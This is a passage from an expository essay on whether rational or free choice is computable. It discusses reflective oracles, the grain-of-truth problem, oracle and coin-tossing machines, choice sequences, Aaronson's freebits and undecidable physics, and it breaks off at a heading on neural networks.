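where *u*(0) and *u*(1) are the expected values of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4. The agent then asks whether *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and performs the action whose number the oracle returns, in this case 0. The agent makes a single query and simulates nobody, so it always reaches a decision, even if the values depend on other agents that consult the oracle in the same way.

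In matching pennies, let *a* be the probability that the first player chooses heads and *b* the probability that the second does. Heads is the better choice for the first player if *b* is greater than ½, and for the second player if *a* is less than ½. If *b* were greater than ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and *b* would be 0. If *b* were less than ½, the first player would always choose tails and *b* would be 1. Only *b* = ½ is consistent, and similar reasoning gives *a* = ½.

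This works for any number of players with two actions each. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the queries they make. Every equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle. If an algorithm could compute the oracle's probabilities to within 1/3, a program could use it to look up the oracle's answer to a query about the program itself, then do the opposite. The program would have no random steps, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, which a precision of 1/3 would be enough to identify. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) nevertheless shows that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*,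 meaning that an algorithm can converge on them by repeatedly revising its answers. At each stage, the algorithm checks a finite table of provisional answers by running the relevant machines for a limited time. It extends the table if it can, and otherwise goes back and tries another. The entries at each level change only finitely often, but nobody can tell in general when the last change has occurred.

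### The grain-of-truth problem

So far the players have known each other's programs. More realistic players have to learn from what the others do. A *Bayesian* player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every move, and chooses the best action given its current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using.

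This condition is hard to satisfy because the other players are Bayesian too. Leike and colleagues give a small example that satisfies it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever. The best strategy for a player with these beliefs is of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be among those they consider.

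Adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If the second player adds the first player's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and its own best strategy may change too. The first player then has to add that new strategy, which can change the first player's best strategy again. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies of players who hold beliefs about that class. The class of all computable strategies is not suitable, because a Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the opponents it considers possible.

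Leike and colleagues solved the problem by using the class of all strategies that a randomized machine can carry out with a given reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. A Bayesian player's beliefs are a weighted mixture of strategies in the class, and a machine with the oracle can use that mixture to find a best action. The player's own strategy therefore belongs to the class that its opponents consider. Machines that might never stop would leave gaps in the strategies' probabilities, but the oracle fills them consistently.

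Earlier results had suggested that no such solution was possible. For example, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if the payoffs of matching pennies are changed by tiny random amounts, rational players will almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. Such players choose at random only when heads and tails have exactly equal value, and random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy that equality. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reply that their framework does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the conflict with Foster and Young's theorem, but it also shows that the oracle has to balance the players' expectations very finely.

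Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, add that it neither stated nor proved the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They construct the required beliefs and prove that Bayesian players come close to equilibrium in known repeated games. They also extend the method to games with more than two actions and show that all their results hold with limit-computable strategies.

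### Unknown games and self-prediction

Players whose beliefs give some probability to the truth (a "grain of truth") can still fail to learn the best strategy if they do not know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. The second could win every round by learning the pattern. But both players start out almost certain that departing from their routine will reduce their rewards to zero forever, so they never experiment and never discover that they are wrong.

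Players can avoid this trap with *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, a player picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The player therefore experiments enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable game. Over time, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller proof, which applies even to players who do not initially know that anyone else exists.

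Wyeth and colleagues also consider an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It predicts its future actions from its past behaviour, much as it would predict another agent's, and chooses the next action that looks best given those predictions. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed this design in 2023, assuming that the agent's actual strategy was among those it considered for itself, but they did not construct a class of strategies for which this was true. Reflective oracles provide such a class, so this kind of self-prediction is at least consistent. These agents assign probabilities to their own later choices while still deciding what to do now, whereas Levi and Spohn had denied that people could assign probabilities to the options they were choosing between.

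Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their observations and their own actions together. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates because mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 3 and mutual defection gives 1. Classical game theory treats the copy's choice as independent of the agent's, so defecting gives a payoff 1 or 2 higher, depending on what the copy does. Both arguments depend on the agent being able to predict its copy consistently. The disagreement is over whether a choice should count as evidence or only as a cause, and computability does not settle it.

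If these agents have a grain of truth, they approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a *Reflective Universal Inductor* exists. This predictor can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, and they present it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

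### A shared oracle and a random step

The proofs for reflective oracles require all players to use the same oracle. Suppose two friends want to meet and can go to either the café or the park. With one reflective oracle, both may go to the café, and with another, both may go to the park. If the friends use different oracles, each may correctly predict what a friend with the same oracle would do and still wait alone. Wyeth and colleagues admit that a shared oracle is hard to justify for real players. They tentatively suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

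Approximating the oracle does not remove this requirement, because the friends would have to use the same approximation procedure and stop it at compatible stages. A procedure that stops at a fixed stage is also an ordinary algorithm, so some program can do the opposite of what it predicts.

The oracle also introduces chance into the agents' choices. In matching pennies, each agent describes its situation to the oracle and performs whichever action the oracle returns. The randomness does not lower the agent's expected payoff, because the oracle randomizes only when both actions have the same expected value. But a libertarian about free will would consider this randomness no better than a coin toss.

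### Is rational choice non-algorithmic?

Matching pennies supports Binmore's conclusion that an ideal of rationality is unattainable, but it does not show that rational choice is non-algorithmic. No pair of definite choices can satisfy both players, so two players with uncomputable powers would fail too. Such powers would not help against the opponent that rewards patience either, because no best reply to it exists.

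Rational players need an uncomputable reflective oracle only if it has to cover every possible machine. In matching pennies, a fair coin is enough. Fallenstein and colleagues also show that an algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute suitable oracle answers for a finite set of queries, provided the machines involved make only those queries and consult the oracle a limited number of times. The uncomputability of a full reflective oracle is therefore not evidence that any particular player is non-algorithmic.

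Knoblauch's theorem gives more support to the non-algorithmic view, because an uncomputable ability would help. Against the opponent that sets tests, a player who could sort *A* from *B* would have a long-run average of 5, while no algorithm can average more than 1. The theorem would imply that people are not algorithms if people were rational in the sense of always playing a best reply when one exists, but nobody has shown that people can sort these sets, as such rationality would require. We could instead call a player rational if it does as well as any algorithm can. By that standard, always defecting is a rational reply to this opponent, because it eventually fails a test and then earns 1 in every round.

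## Which formal models include a step that no algorithm fixes?

Turing compares a person calculating on paper to an *automatic machine*, whose rule table fixes every move. The same 1936 paper defines *choice machines*, whose tables sometimes allow more than one move. The machine then stops until "an external operator" makes an arbitrary choice. If the customer in the café were a choice machine, they would read the menu, rule out everything they could not afford, and wait for the operator to choose tea or coffee.

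Turing had mathematical proofs in mind. The rules of an axiom system determine which steps are allowed but not which to take next. An operator who chooses the next step is convenient but not necessary. If each choice is between finitely many options, an automatic machine can try every series of choices, shortest first, and will eventually find any proof the operator could have found.

An automatic machine may not be able to reproduce an operator's choices. If the operator presses keys for ever according to the answers to the halting problem, no algorithm generates the resulting sequence, even though the machine's own rules are ordinary. The definition specifies exactly where the choice occurs, but not whether the operator is a person, a coin or another Turing machine.

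### Oracle machines

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a doctoral thesis published in 1939, Turing gave machines a different kind of outside help. An *oracle machine* has access to an oracle that determines whether a number belongs to a fixed set. Ord and Kieu describe the procedure in *Using biased coins as oracles*. The machine writes a special symbol twice on its tape, and the number of squares between the two marks is the number to be tested. The machine then enters one of two states, depending on whether that number is in the set. Turing said little about the oracle except that it could not be a machine.

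A function is *computable relative to* a set if some Turing machine with an oracle for that set computes it. Let *K* be the set of programs that stop when run on their own text. With an oracle for *K*, a machine can solve the halting problem for every ordinary program and input. Suppose a customer will order coffee once a certain program stops, and not before. The machine can find out whether the customer will ever order with one question to the oracle.

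These more powerful machines have a halting problem of their own. The original proof still works if the supposed solver and the program built from it both have the oracle for *K*, so the same contradiction shows that no machine with this oracle can tell, for every such machine, whether it stops. (Reflective oracles do answer questions about machines that consult them, but they avoid the contradiction only by answering some questions at random.)

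We call this new halting problem *K*′. An oracle for *K*′ can answer questions that an oracle for *K* cannot, such as whether an ordinary program stops on every possible input. To find out, we write a machine that uses *K* to search for an input on which the program runs for ever, then ask the *K*′ oracle whether the search ends. But machines with an oracle for *K*′ have their own halting problem, *K*″, and so on. The hierarchy has no top, because even a single oracle that covered *K*, *K*′, *K*″ and all the later sets in this series would have a halting problem that no machine using it could solve.

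Lloyd's theorem about predictors also holds at every level. If agents can consult *K*, no predictor limited to the same oracle can predict all of them correctly, but one with an oracle for *K*′ can. Being more powerful than a Turing machine therefore doesn't make an agent unpredictable to every predictor.

An oracle does not make an agent free either, because all its answers are fixed in advance. The claim that people are oracle machines also has no content until someone specifies the oracle. Ord and Kieu note that every function from numbers to numbers has an oracle machine that computes it, since the oracle can encode the function's values.

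### Machines that toss coins

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues showed that whether tossing a coin lets a machine compute more functions depends on the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. If the bias is a computable number, such as 1/2 or 1/π, a Turing machine without a coin can compute any function that the coin-tossing machine computes with some fixed positive probability.

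This is consistent with the fact that a fair coin almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence. To compute a function, a machine has to produce that function's values, but the coin produces a different sequence on each run, and the chance that it matches an uncomputable sequence chosen in advance is zero.

The fixed probability in the theorem is the probability that the machine gets all the function's values right together. A machine that guesses by tossing a fair coin has a one-half chance of being right about whether any given program stops, but its chance of being right about every program is zero.

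To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a machine with a fair coin gets a whole function right on one run in ten. If we recalculated the chance of success after every toss, it would climb towards 1 on almost every successful run. Some finite series of opening tosses must therefore raise the chance above 90%. A program with those tosses written in can then find the most probable answer for each input, as it would for a coin-tossing predictor. Such a program exists even if nobody knows which opening tosses to use. With a biased coin, the program must also weight each series of tosses by its probability, which it can calculate as precisely as necessary if the bias is computable.

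If the bias is uncomputable, the program cannot calculate these weights, and the coin can act as an oracle. Suppose the *n*-th binary digit of the probability of heads is 1 if program *n* halts when run on its own text, and 0 otherwise. A machine can estimate this probability by counting heads. Ord and Kieu show that 2^(*j*+2*k*−2) tosses are enough to estimate it to within 1/2ᵏ, with at most a 1/2ʲ chance of failure. For example, 2²⁸ (about 268 million) tosses are enough to estimate it to within about a thousandth, with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure.

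If an estimate of 0.01111111 is accurate only to within 1/16, even its first digit after the point could be wrong, because the true value might be slightly above 0.1. The machine therefore keeps improving the estimate until the accurate part contains both a 0 and a 1 after the digit it needs. It can then solve the halting problem for any program with any reliability short of certainty.

All of the extra power comes from the coin's bias, a fixed number. The tosses only let the machine measure it. Ord and Kieu call it "very careless" to say that randomness never increases a machine's power, because a bias picked at random between 0 and 1 would be uncomputable with probability 1. That is correct, but a bias picked this way would encode an arbitrary set, and nobody would know which questions they could answer from its digits.

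Ord and Kieu also consider whether such a coin could exist. A *qubit*, a quantum system that gives one of two results when measured, behaves like a biased coin, but measuring it destroys its state, so nobody can toss the same qubit repeatedly. A source of qubits with varying biases would avoid this difficulty if the average bias were uncomputable. But solving the halting problem would require setting that average to exactly the right value, which Ord and Kieu consider very unlikely to be possible.

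### Brouwer's choice sequences

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer (1881–1966) made free choice part of mathematics. He founded *intuitionism*, which treats mathematics as a creation of the mind and counts a statement as true only when there is a proof of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008) explains that intuitionists regard an infinite sequence as a process that generates one term after another and is never finished. Brouwer allowed an idealised mind, the *Creating Subject*, to choose the terms freely. The result is a *choice sequence*, which has only finitely many terms at any stage.

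The subject may also follow a law, for example by listing the prime numbers, and may adopt or abandon a law along the way. In the 1960s, the logician Georg Kreisel studied the opposite extreme, *lawless* sequences, of which nobody can ever know more than a finite initial part in advance. Moschovakis (2015), in *Choice Sequences and Their Uses*, lists Kreisel's axioms, including these two:

- *Density:* for every finite list of terms, some lawless sequence begins with that list.
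- *Open data:* if a statement is true of a lawless sequence, then some finite initial part of the sequence guarantees it, so the statement is also true of every lawless sequence that begins in the same way.

Suppose that a customer's daily orders form a lawless sequence. We can prove that they do not follow any law, such as "always tea". If they did, then by the open-data axiom there would be some *n* such that every lawless sequence with the same first *n* orders also followed that law. But by density, one of those sequences breaks the law at order *n* + 1. If we count every algorithm as a law, as Moschovakis thinks reasonable, no lawless sequence is computable.

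We therefore know that the customer will not order tea for ever. But we cannot name a day by which they must have ordered coffee, because for any day we name, some lawless sequence has tea on every day up to and including that one.

Choice sequences also conflict with ordinary logic, in which every sequence of orders either is tea throughout or is not. An intuitionist can assert this only with a method that establishes one of the two alternatives for any choice sequence, including those that follow a law. By Brouwer's *continuity principle*, such a method must reach its answer from finitely many orders. Given a sequence of nothing but tea, it would have to answer "always tea" after some number of orders. It would then wrongly give the same answer for a sequence that begins with those orders and later switches to coffee. No such method exists, so the intuitionist rejects the general statement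 as false.

A classical mathematician would reply that one of the alternatives is true even if nobody can find out which. The argument also depends on the continuity principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has given a completely satisfactory justification of this principle for all choice sequences. The case for the principle is stronger if we consider only lawless sequences.

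### Free, uncomputable and random sequences

A freely chosen sequence need not be uncomputable, since the subject can always decide to follow a program from then on. Kreisel and the Dutch logician Anne Troelstra developed a formal theory of choice sequences in which one can prove that no choice sequence differs from every lawlike one. Moschovakis proved in 1971 that a standard system of intuitionistic analysis is consistent with the assumption that no sequence is uncomputable. Intuitionists distinguish this assumption from the stronger claim that every sequence has a program that generates it, which would make some of Brouwer's main theorems fail.

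Lawless sequences also differ from random ones. Moschovakis calls a sequence *relatively lawless* if every lawlike predictor, which reads the terms so far and forecasts some of the next ones, is right at some point. This condition excludes every statistical pattern. For example, one predictor might always forecast a run of teas ninety-nine times as long as the customer's history so far. When it is right, tea makes up at least 99% of the orders up to the end of that run. Another predictor might forecast equally long runs of coffee. Varying such predictors shows that tea's share keeps swinging between the two extremes and never settles. With a fair coin, the share of heads almost certainly settles at one half, so the coin almost never generates a relatively lawless sequence.

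Kreisel's theory of lawless sequences does not require anyone to actually make free choices. It has no new consequences for lawlike objects, and logicians can translate its general statements about lawless sequences into statements that do not mention them. A mathematician can therefore use the theory and treat the free subject as a figure of speech.

Attempts to describe the subject have been more controversial. In some of Brouwer's arguments, the terms of a sequence depend on the subject's progress. For example, the *n*-th term might be 1 if the subject has proved a certain statement by stage *n*, and 0 otherwise. *Individual choice sequences* (2025) recounts that Troelstra's 1969 theory of the subject classified such sequences as lawlike, and that Troelstra derived a paradox from this. Whether they are lawlike depends on whether a law fixes what the subject will discover, which is very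 close to the original question about free choice.

The Swiss physicist Nicolas Gisin has used choice sequences to argue that the future is open. Classical mechanics is deterministic only if the position of each particle already has infinitely many definite digits. Gisin argues that a finite region of space cannot contain infinite information, and proposes that the later digits come into existence only as time passes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, those digits eventually make a large difference, so even Newton's laws would leave the future open. But Gisin attributes the new digits to random natural processes, which do not give an agent control over them.

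### Unpredictability without probabilities

We cannot assign a relatively lawless customer even a long-run probability of ordering tea. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether human beings might be physically unpredictable in a similar way. The idea comes from economics, where *Knightian uncertainty*, named after Frank Knight, means uncertainty that people have no agreed way to express in probabilities. Almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but people don't agree nearly as well on the probability that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years.

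Aaronson calls a system free if no outside observer, however advanced their technology, could predict its behaviour even probabilistically without destroying the system. He regards this *Knightian freedom* as necessary for free will but distinct from it. Ordinary chance is not enough for him. If a robot got its random numbers from radioactive decay and someone replaced the decaying atoms with a pseudo-random generator, it would be strange to say that the robot had lost its free will.

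Quantum mechanics gives the probability of every possible measurement result if we know the system's quantum state. Aaronson therefore looks for Knightian uncertainty in the state itself, and ultimately in the state of the universe at the Big Bang, which no known law fixes. In classical physics, an observer could in principle measure the relevant details without disturbing the system. Quantum mechanics rules this out through the *no-cloning theorem*, which says that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown state. A qubit's state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the probabilities of the two results. Copying it would require producing a state with the terms α², αβ and β², which is impossible because quantum states evolve linearly.

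A *freebit* is a qubit about which even an ideal observer would have Knightian uncertainty. Its state must go back to the early universe without passing through anything that would have let an observer work it out. Aaronson suggests that a freebit could affect a choice through a photon that reaches the brain and slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell. The channel would open, the cell would fire when it otherwise would not have, and the effect would spread until the person chose differently.

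Nothing in this picture is uncomputable. Aaronson accepts that, as far as anyone knows, a quantum Turing machine (and therefore an ordinary one) could simulate the universe given the initial state as input. The predictor has the right algorithm but lacks part of the input. Aaronson finds a hint of this view in a 1954 postcard from Turing to the logician Robin Gandy, which includes the lines "Science is a Differential Equation. Religion is a Boundary Condition."

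### Conditions that freebits must meet

Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture and claims only that it is sensible and that evidence could refute it. For example, it would be wrong if scientists learned to predict people as accurately as they predict comets, or if physicists found a simple description of the universe's initial state that, together with our place in the universe, gave probabilities for our choices.

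For the picture to hold, a tiny quantum event would also have to influence a decision through the brain within a reasonable time. Ten seconds would presumably be acceptable, but a year would not. The event must also have no large-scale effects except through the brain, because an observer could measure any others and use them to predict the decision.

Finally, the quantum state must not have what Aaronson calls a *past macroscopic determinant*, an earlier large-scale fact from which an observer could have worked out the state. For instance, if the photons came from a laser in the next room, an observer could inspect the laser instead of the photons. His best candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, many of which have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But the hot gas that emitted them might be a determinant, and a person shielded from this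 radiation deep in a mine would apparently lose their freedom. He concludes that these photons cannot be the whole explanation, and leaves open whether any suitable states exist.

### Objections to the freebit picture

People are often easy to predict. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that used patterns in a person's key presses to guess which of two keys they would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time. He argues that this partial success is compatible with freebits, which might matter only in a few decisions that shape a person's life. His argument is consistent, but it makes the freebit picture harder to test.

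Some statisticians deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that the bets a rational person would accept reveal a probability for any event. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet, and that rational people can start from different probabilities. But such disagreement isn't enough to establish a freebit, since people can disagree about a system whose state an observer could easily measure. The case for freebits must therefore rest mostly on the no-cloning theorem and the absence of a determinant.

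The weather is also chaotic, yet few people would call it free. Aaronson thinks that one extra butterfly would hardly change the *probability* of a storm, because the unmeasured motion of the rest of the atmosphere would outweigh its effect. A brain may be different, since a single cell on the verge of firing could change what a person does. He presents this contrast as plausible, but only neuroscience can establish it.

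The objection Aaronson considers most serious involves a deterministic computer program that converses as well as a person and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between options that seem equally good. If the gerbil's movements involve Knightian uncertainty, the combined system is free by his definition. Disconnecting the gerbil would end this freedom, although the program would be just as intelligent.

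He replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, whereas it might be impossible to separate the source of uncertainty in a brain from the person's thinking. That depends on whether the brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought, so that microscopic events count only as random noise. If there is no such layer, nobody could make an exact copy of a person. But the uncertain events might still have nothing to do with the person's reasons for choosing.

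Another problem is that a freebit's state existed billions of years before the person did. Following the philosopher Carl Hoefer and others, Aaronson replies that the basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so we may say that today's choice explains the photon's earlier state rather than the reverse. To prevent contradictions, he allows such backward explanation only for microscopic facts that have left no record, and he does not let those facts cause anything else. But he concedes that when a choice and a microscopic fact could each explain the other, we make the choice the cause "purely by convention". An incompatibilist who wants the customer to settle the matter needs more than a convention, since the physics implies only that the photon and the order match.

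Aaronson does not treat freebits as a small inner person who makes decisions. In his view, the brain decides, and freebits are no more the essence of a person than the fatty coating that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. This avoids a regress, but a freebit still plays the same role as the operator of a choice machine, the coin and the Creating Subject. Each is where "tea" or "coffee" enters the model, and the model does not explain how anyone chooses between them.

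## Can physical dynamics be deterministic but uncomputable?

In Aaronson's freebit picture, an algorithm could simulate the universe if given the missing part of the initial state. The physicist Roger Penrose has instead imagined universes in which the initial state is known exactly and a strict law fixes every later state, but no algorithm can compute those later states. Mark Buchanan described one of these universes in a 2024 *Nature Physics* column titled "Human intelligence is not computable".

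### Penrose's toy universe

A polyomino is a shape made of equal squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in Tetris. A set of polyominoes *tiles the plane* if copies of its shapes can cover an infinite flat surface without gaps or overlaps. In Penrose's universe, time advances in steps, and the next state depends on whether a particular set of polyominoes tiles the plane.

To write down such a law, we can number all the finite sets of polyominoes and let the state be a pair of numbers (*m*, *n*), starting with (0, 0):

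- If set *m* tiles the plane, the next state is (*m* + 1, *n*).
- If it does not, the next state is (*n* + 1, *m*).

These rules have the same form as an earlier example in Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In klen's summary of that example on Physics Forums, the test is whether a universal Turing machine stops when given *m*.

Each state has exactly one successor, so the universe is deterministic. The two numbers take turns moving up the list of sets, and the history of states shows which sets tile the plane (except set 0, because both rules lead from (0, 0) to (1, 0)). An algorithm that generated the whole history could therefore solve the tiling problem for every set. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can do this for square tiles with marked edges, and the result carries over to polyominoes because bumps and notches on their edges can replace the markings.

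An algorithm can settle many individual cases. If a set cannot tile the plane, it cannot cover some finite square, and a long enough search will find such a square. If a set can tile the plane in a repeating pattern, a search will find the pattern. If every set that tiles the plane could do so in a repeating pattern, running both searches at once would settle every case. But the problem is undecidable, so some sets must tile the plane only in patterns that never repeat. According to the online magazine Plus, the first such set found had 20,426 shapes, and Penrose later found one with two.

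When the toy universe reaches a set of this kind, both searches run forever, yet the universe moves to its next state in a single step. Penrose's law includes no mechanism for this step and simply gives the universe the powers of an oracle machine. The example proves that determinism does not imply computability, but the claim in Buchanan's title needs two further premises: that real physics contains such a law and that human thought depends on it. Penrose defends them with an argument from Gödel's theorems about mathematical proof.

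### Computable steps and undecidable futures

In many examples from physics, unlike in the toy universe, an algorithm can compute each step, but some questions about the unlimited future are undecidable. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that even the motion of a single point can have this property.

The point's coordinates can store a Turing machine's tape. Suppose the tape contains only 0s and 1s. The symbols from the head rightwards become the binary digits of *x*, and those to the left of the head become the digits of *y*. When the head moves right, the first digit of *x* becomes the first digit of *y*. Geometrically, this stretches a square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it in two and stacks the pieces. Several such squares, one for each internal state of the machine, can reproduce the whole rule table. We can calculate the point's next position, but deciding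 whether it will ever enter the "halt" square is the halting problem.

This differs from ordinary chaos, in which small errors in measuring the initial state grow until a forecast is useless. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, note that weather forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for 1 September next year. In a system that can simulate any Turing machine, even such long-run statistics can be uncomputable, and knowing the initial state exactly doesn't help.

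Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for quantum materials. They consider a square grid of particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. The *spectral gap* is the difference between the grid's two lowest energies. The material is *gapped* if this difference stays above some fixed positive value as the grid grows without limit, and *gapless* if the energies above the lowest instead form a continuous range. For each number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues construct a material that is gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input *n* and gapless if it does not.

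In their construction, the grid's lowest-energy state contains a record of the machine's entire run. The particles form a non-repeating tiling that contains squares of ever larger sizes, and each square holds its own copy of the run, with limited space. Every copy that halts adds a little energy. If the machine halts, the number of halting copies grows with the area of the grid, so the energy they add grows without limit. If it never halts, the copies add no energy. The rest of the construction turns this difference in energy into the presence or absence of a gap.

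A computer can calculate the gap for a grid of any fixed size. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that this makes the undecidability result meaningless. The objection is right about any actual piece of material, whose size is fixed, but it goes too far. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) notes that a grid may look gapless until it reaches a certain size and then become gapped, and that no algorithm can compute this size for every material in the family.

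The result may also depend on extremely precise interactions. A later proof extended it to a line of particles, but *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that this version is fragile. Special markers divide the line into segments, and an exact cancellation of energies leaves each segment with a tiny reduction in energy. This reduction shrinks very quickly as segments get longer. If each marker adds even a little energy, this outweighs the reduction for all segments beyond a certain length. Runs that need a longer segment to halt then no longer affect the gap, so checking a finite number of short lines is enough to determine whether the gap exists. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not know whether the two-dimensional version is equally fragile, because its tiling is much more rigid.

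Fluids can also compute. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a steady flow of a frictionless fluid on a three-dimensional sphere with a specially chosen geometry. The velocity at each point never changes, but a particle carried by the flow can follow the steps of any Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer every question about where particles will eventually go. A version in ordinary flat space needs infinite energy, and Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas accept in *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) that it is not physical. In *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021), the flow changes over time and performs the computation, but in a space that may need as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

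The mathematician Terence Tao proposed using fluid computers to prove that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI have since found a blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that, two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that blow-up can happen even without an outside force. Their proof starts from an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and it needs no fluid computer. Blow-up also differs from uncomputability, because in blow-up a smooth solution stops existing, whereas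 an uncomputable solution exists but no algorithm can find it.

### Uncomputable waves from computable data

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start in a computable state, which an algorithm can describe as accurately as we like, and reach an uncomputable state after a finite time. Their example uses the standard equation for three-dimensional waves such as sound.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that the wave is at rest at time 0, travels at speed 1, and has an initial height *f*(*r*) that depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. Waves from the sphere at distance 1 all reach the centre at time 1, and the height there is then

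*f*(1) + *f*′(1),

where *f*′(1) is the slope of *f* at distance 1. Now build *f* by adding up ripples. For every program *n* = 1, 2, 3, … that stops when run on its own text, let *s* be the number of steps it takes, and add the ripple

4⁻ⁿ 2⁻ˢ sin(2ˢ(*r* − 1)),

made to fade away at distances far from 1. To compute *f* to within 2⁻ᵏ, an algorithm only has to run the first *k* programs for *k* steps each, because all the ripples it misses add up to less than that. So *f* is computable. At *r* = 1 every ripple has height 0 and slope 4⁻ⁿ. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore the sum of 4⁻ⁿ over all the programs that stop. In base 4, the *n*-th digit of this number is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it does not, so no algorithm can compute the number.

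Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on what counts as a description of a wave. The description of *f* above gives its heights but not its slopes, and no algorithm can compute the slope at distance 1. If a description must include slopes, the initial state is already uncomputable, and focusing the wave turns the uncomputable slope into an uncomputable height. Weihrauch and Zhong proved that an algorithm can compute the later heights of a wave from its initial heights and slopes.

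*Goedel and Physics* similarly attributes the result to initial data that are not very smooth. In this example, if distances are in metres, a program that stops after 40 steps requires ripples narrower than an atom. Learning about program 100 would require measuring the height to about one part in 10⁶⁰. A real detector also responds to an average over a small region, and this average is computable if the region's size and position are computable. Copeland and colleagues consider whether the initial states that Pour-El and Richards need can exist in nature an open question.

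### Rounding errors in chaotic systems

Computers can also get chaotic systems wrong simply because they round numbers. *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (Highfield, 2026) describes research by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang on the generalised Bernoulli map. The map multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant greater than 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. We then apply the map to the result, and repeat.

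If the constant is 2, each step deletes the first binary digit after the point. Starting from 0.1011, we get 0.011, 0.11, 0.1 and then 0, and stay there. A computer that stores 24 digits after the point will always reach 0 within 24 steps, whereas with exact arithmetic the process never settles for almost every starting number. Highfield reports that other constants can produce simulations that look plausible but contain significant errors, and that storing more digits does not fix the problem. He uses this to question whether a digital computer could reproduce a brain.

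The errors matter for practical simulations, but they do not make the map uncomputable, because a Turing machine can use as many digits as it needs. To find the first *k* digits after *n* doublings, it can compute the first *n* + *k* digits of the starting number and delete the first *n*. If we only want the typical long-run statistics, even a small computer can reproduce them by appending a random digit to the number after each doubling.

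### Neural networks with real-valued weights

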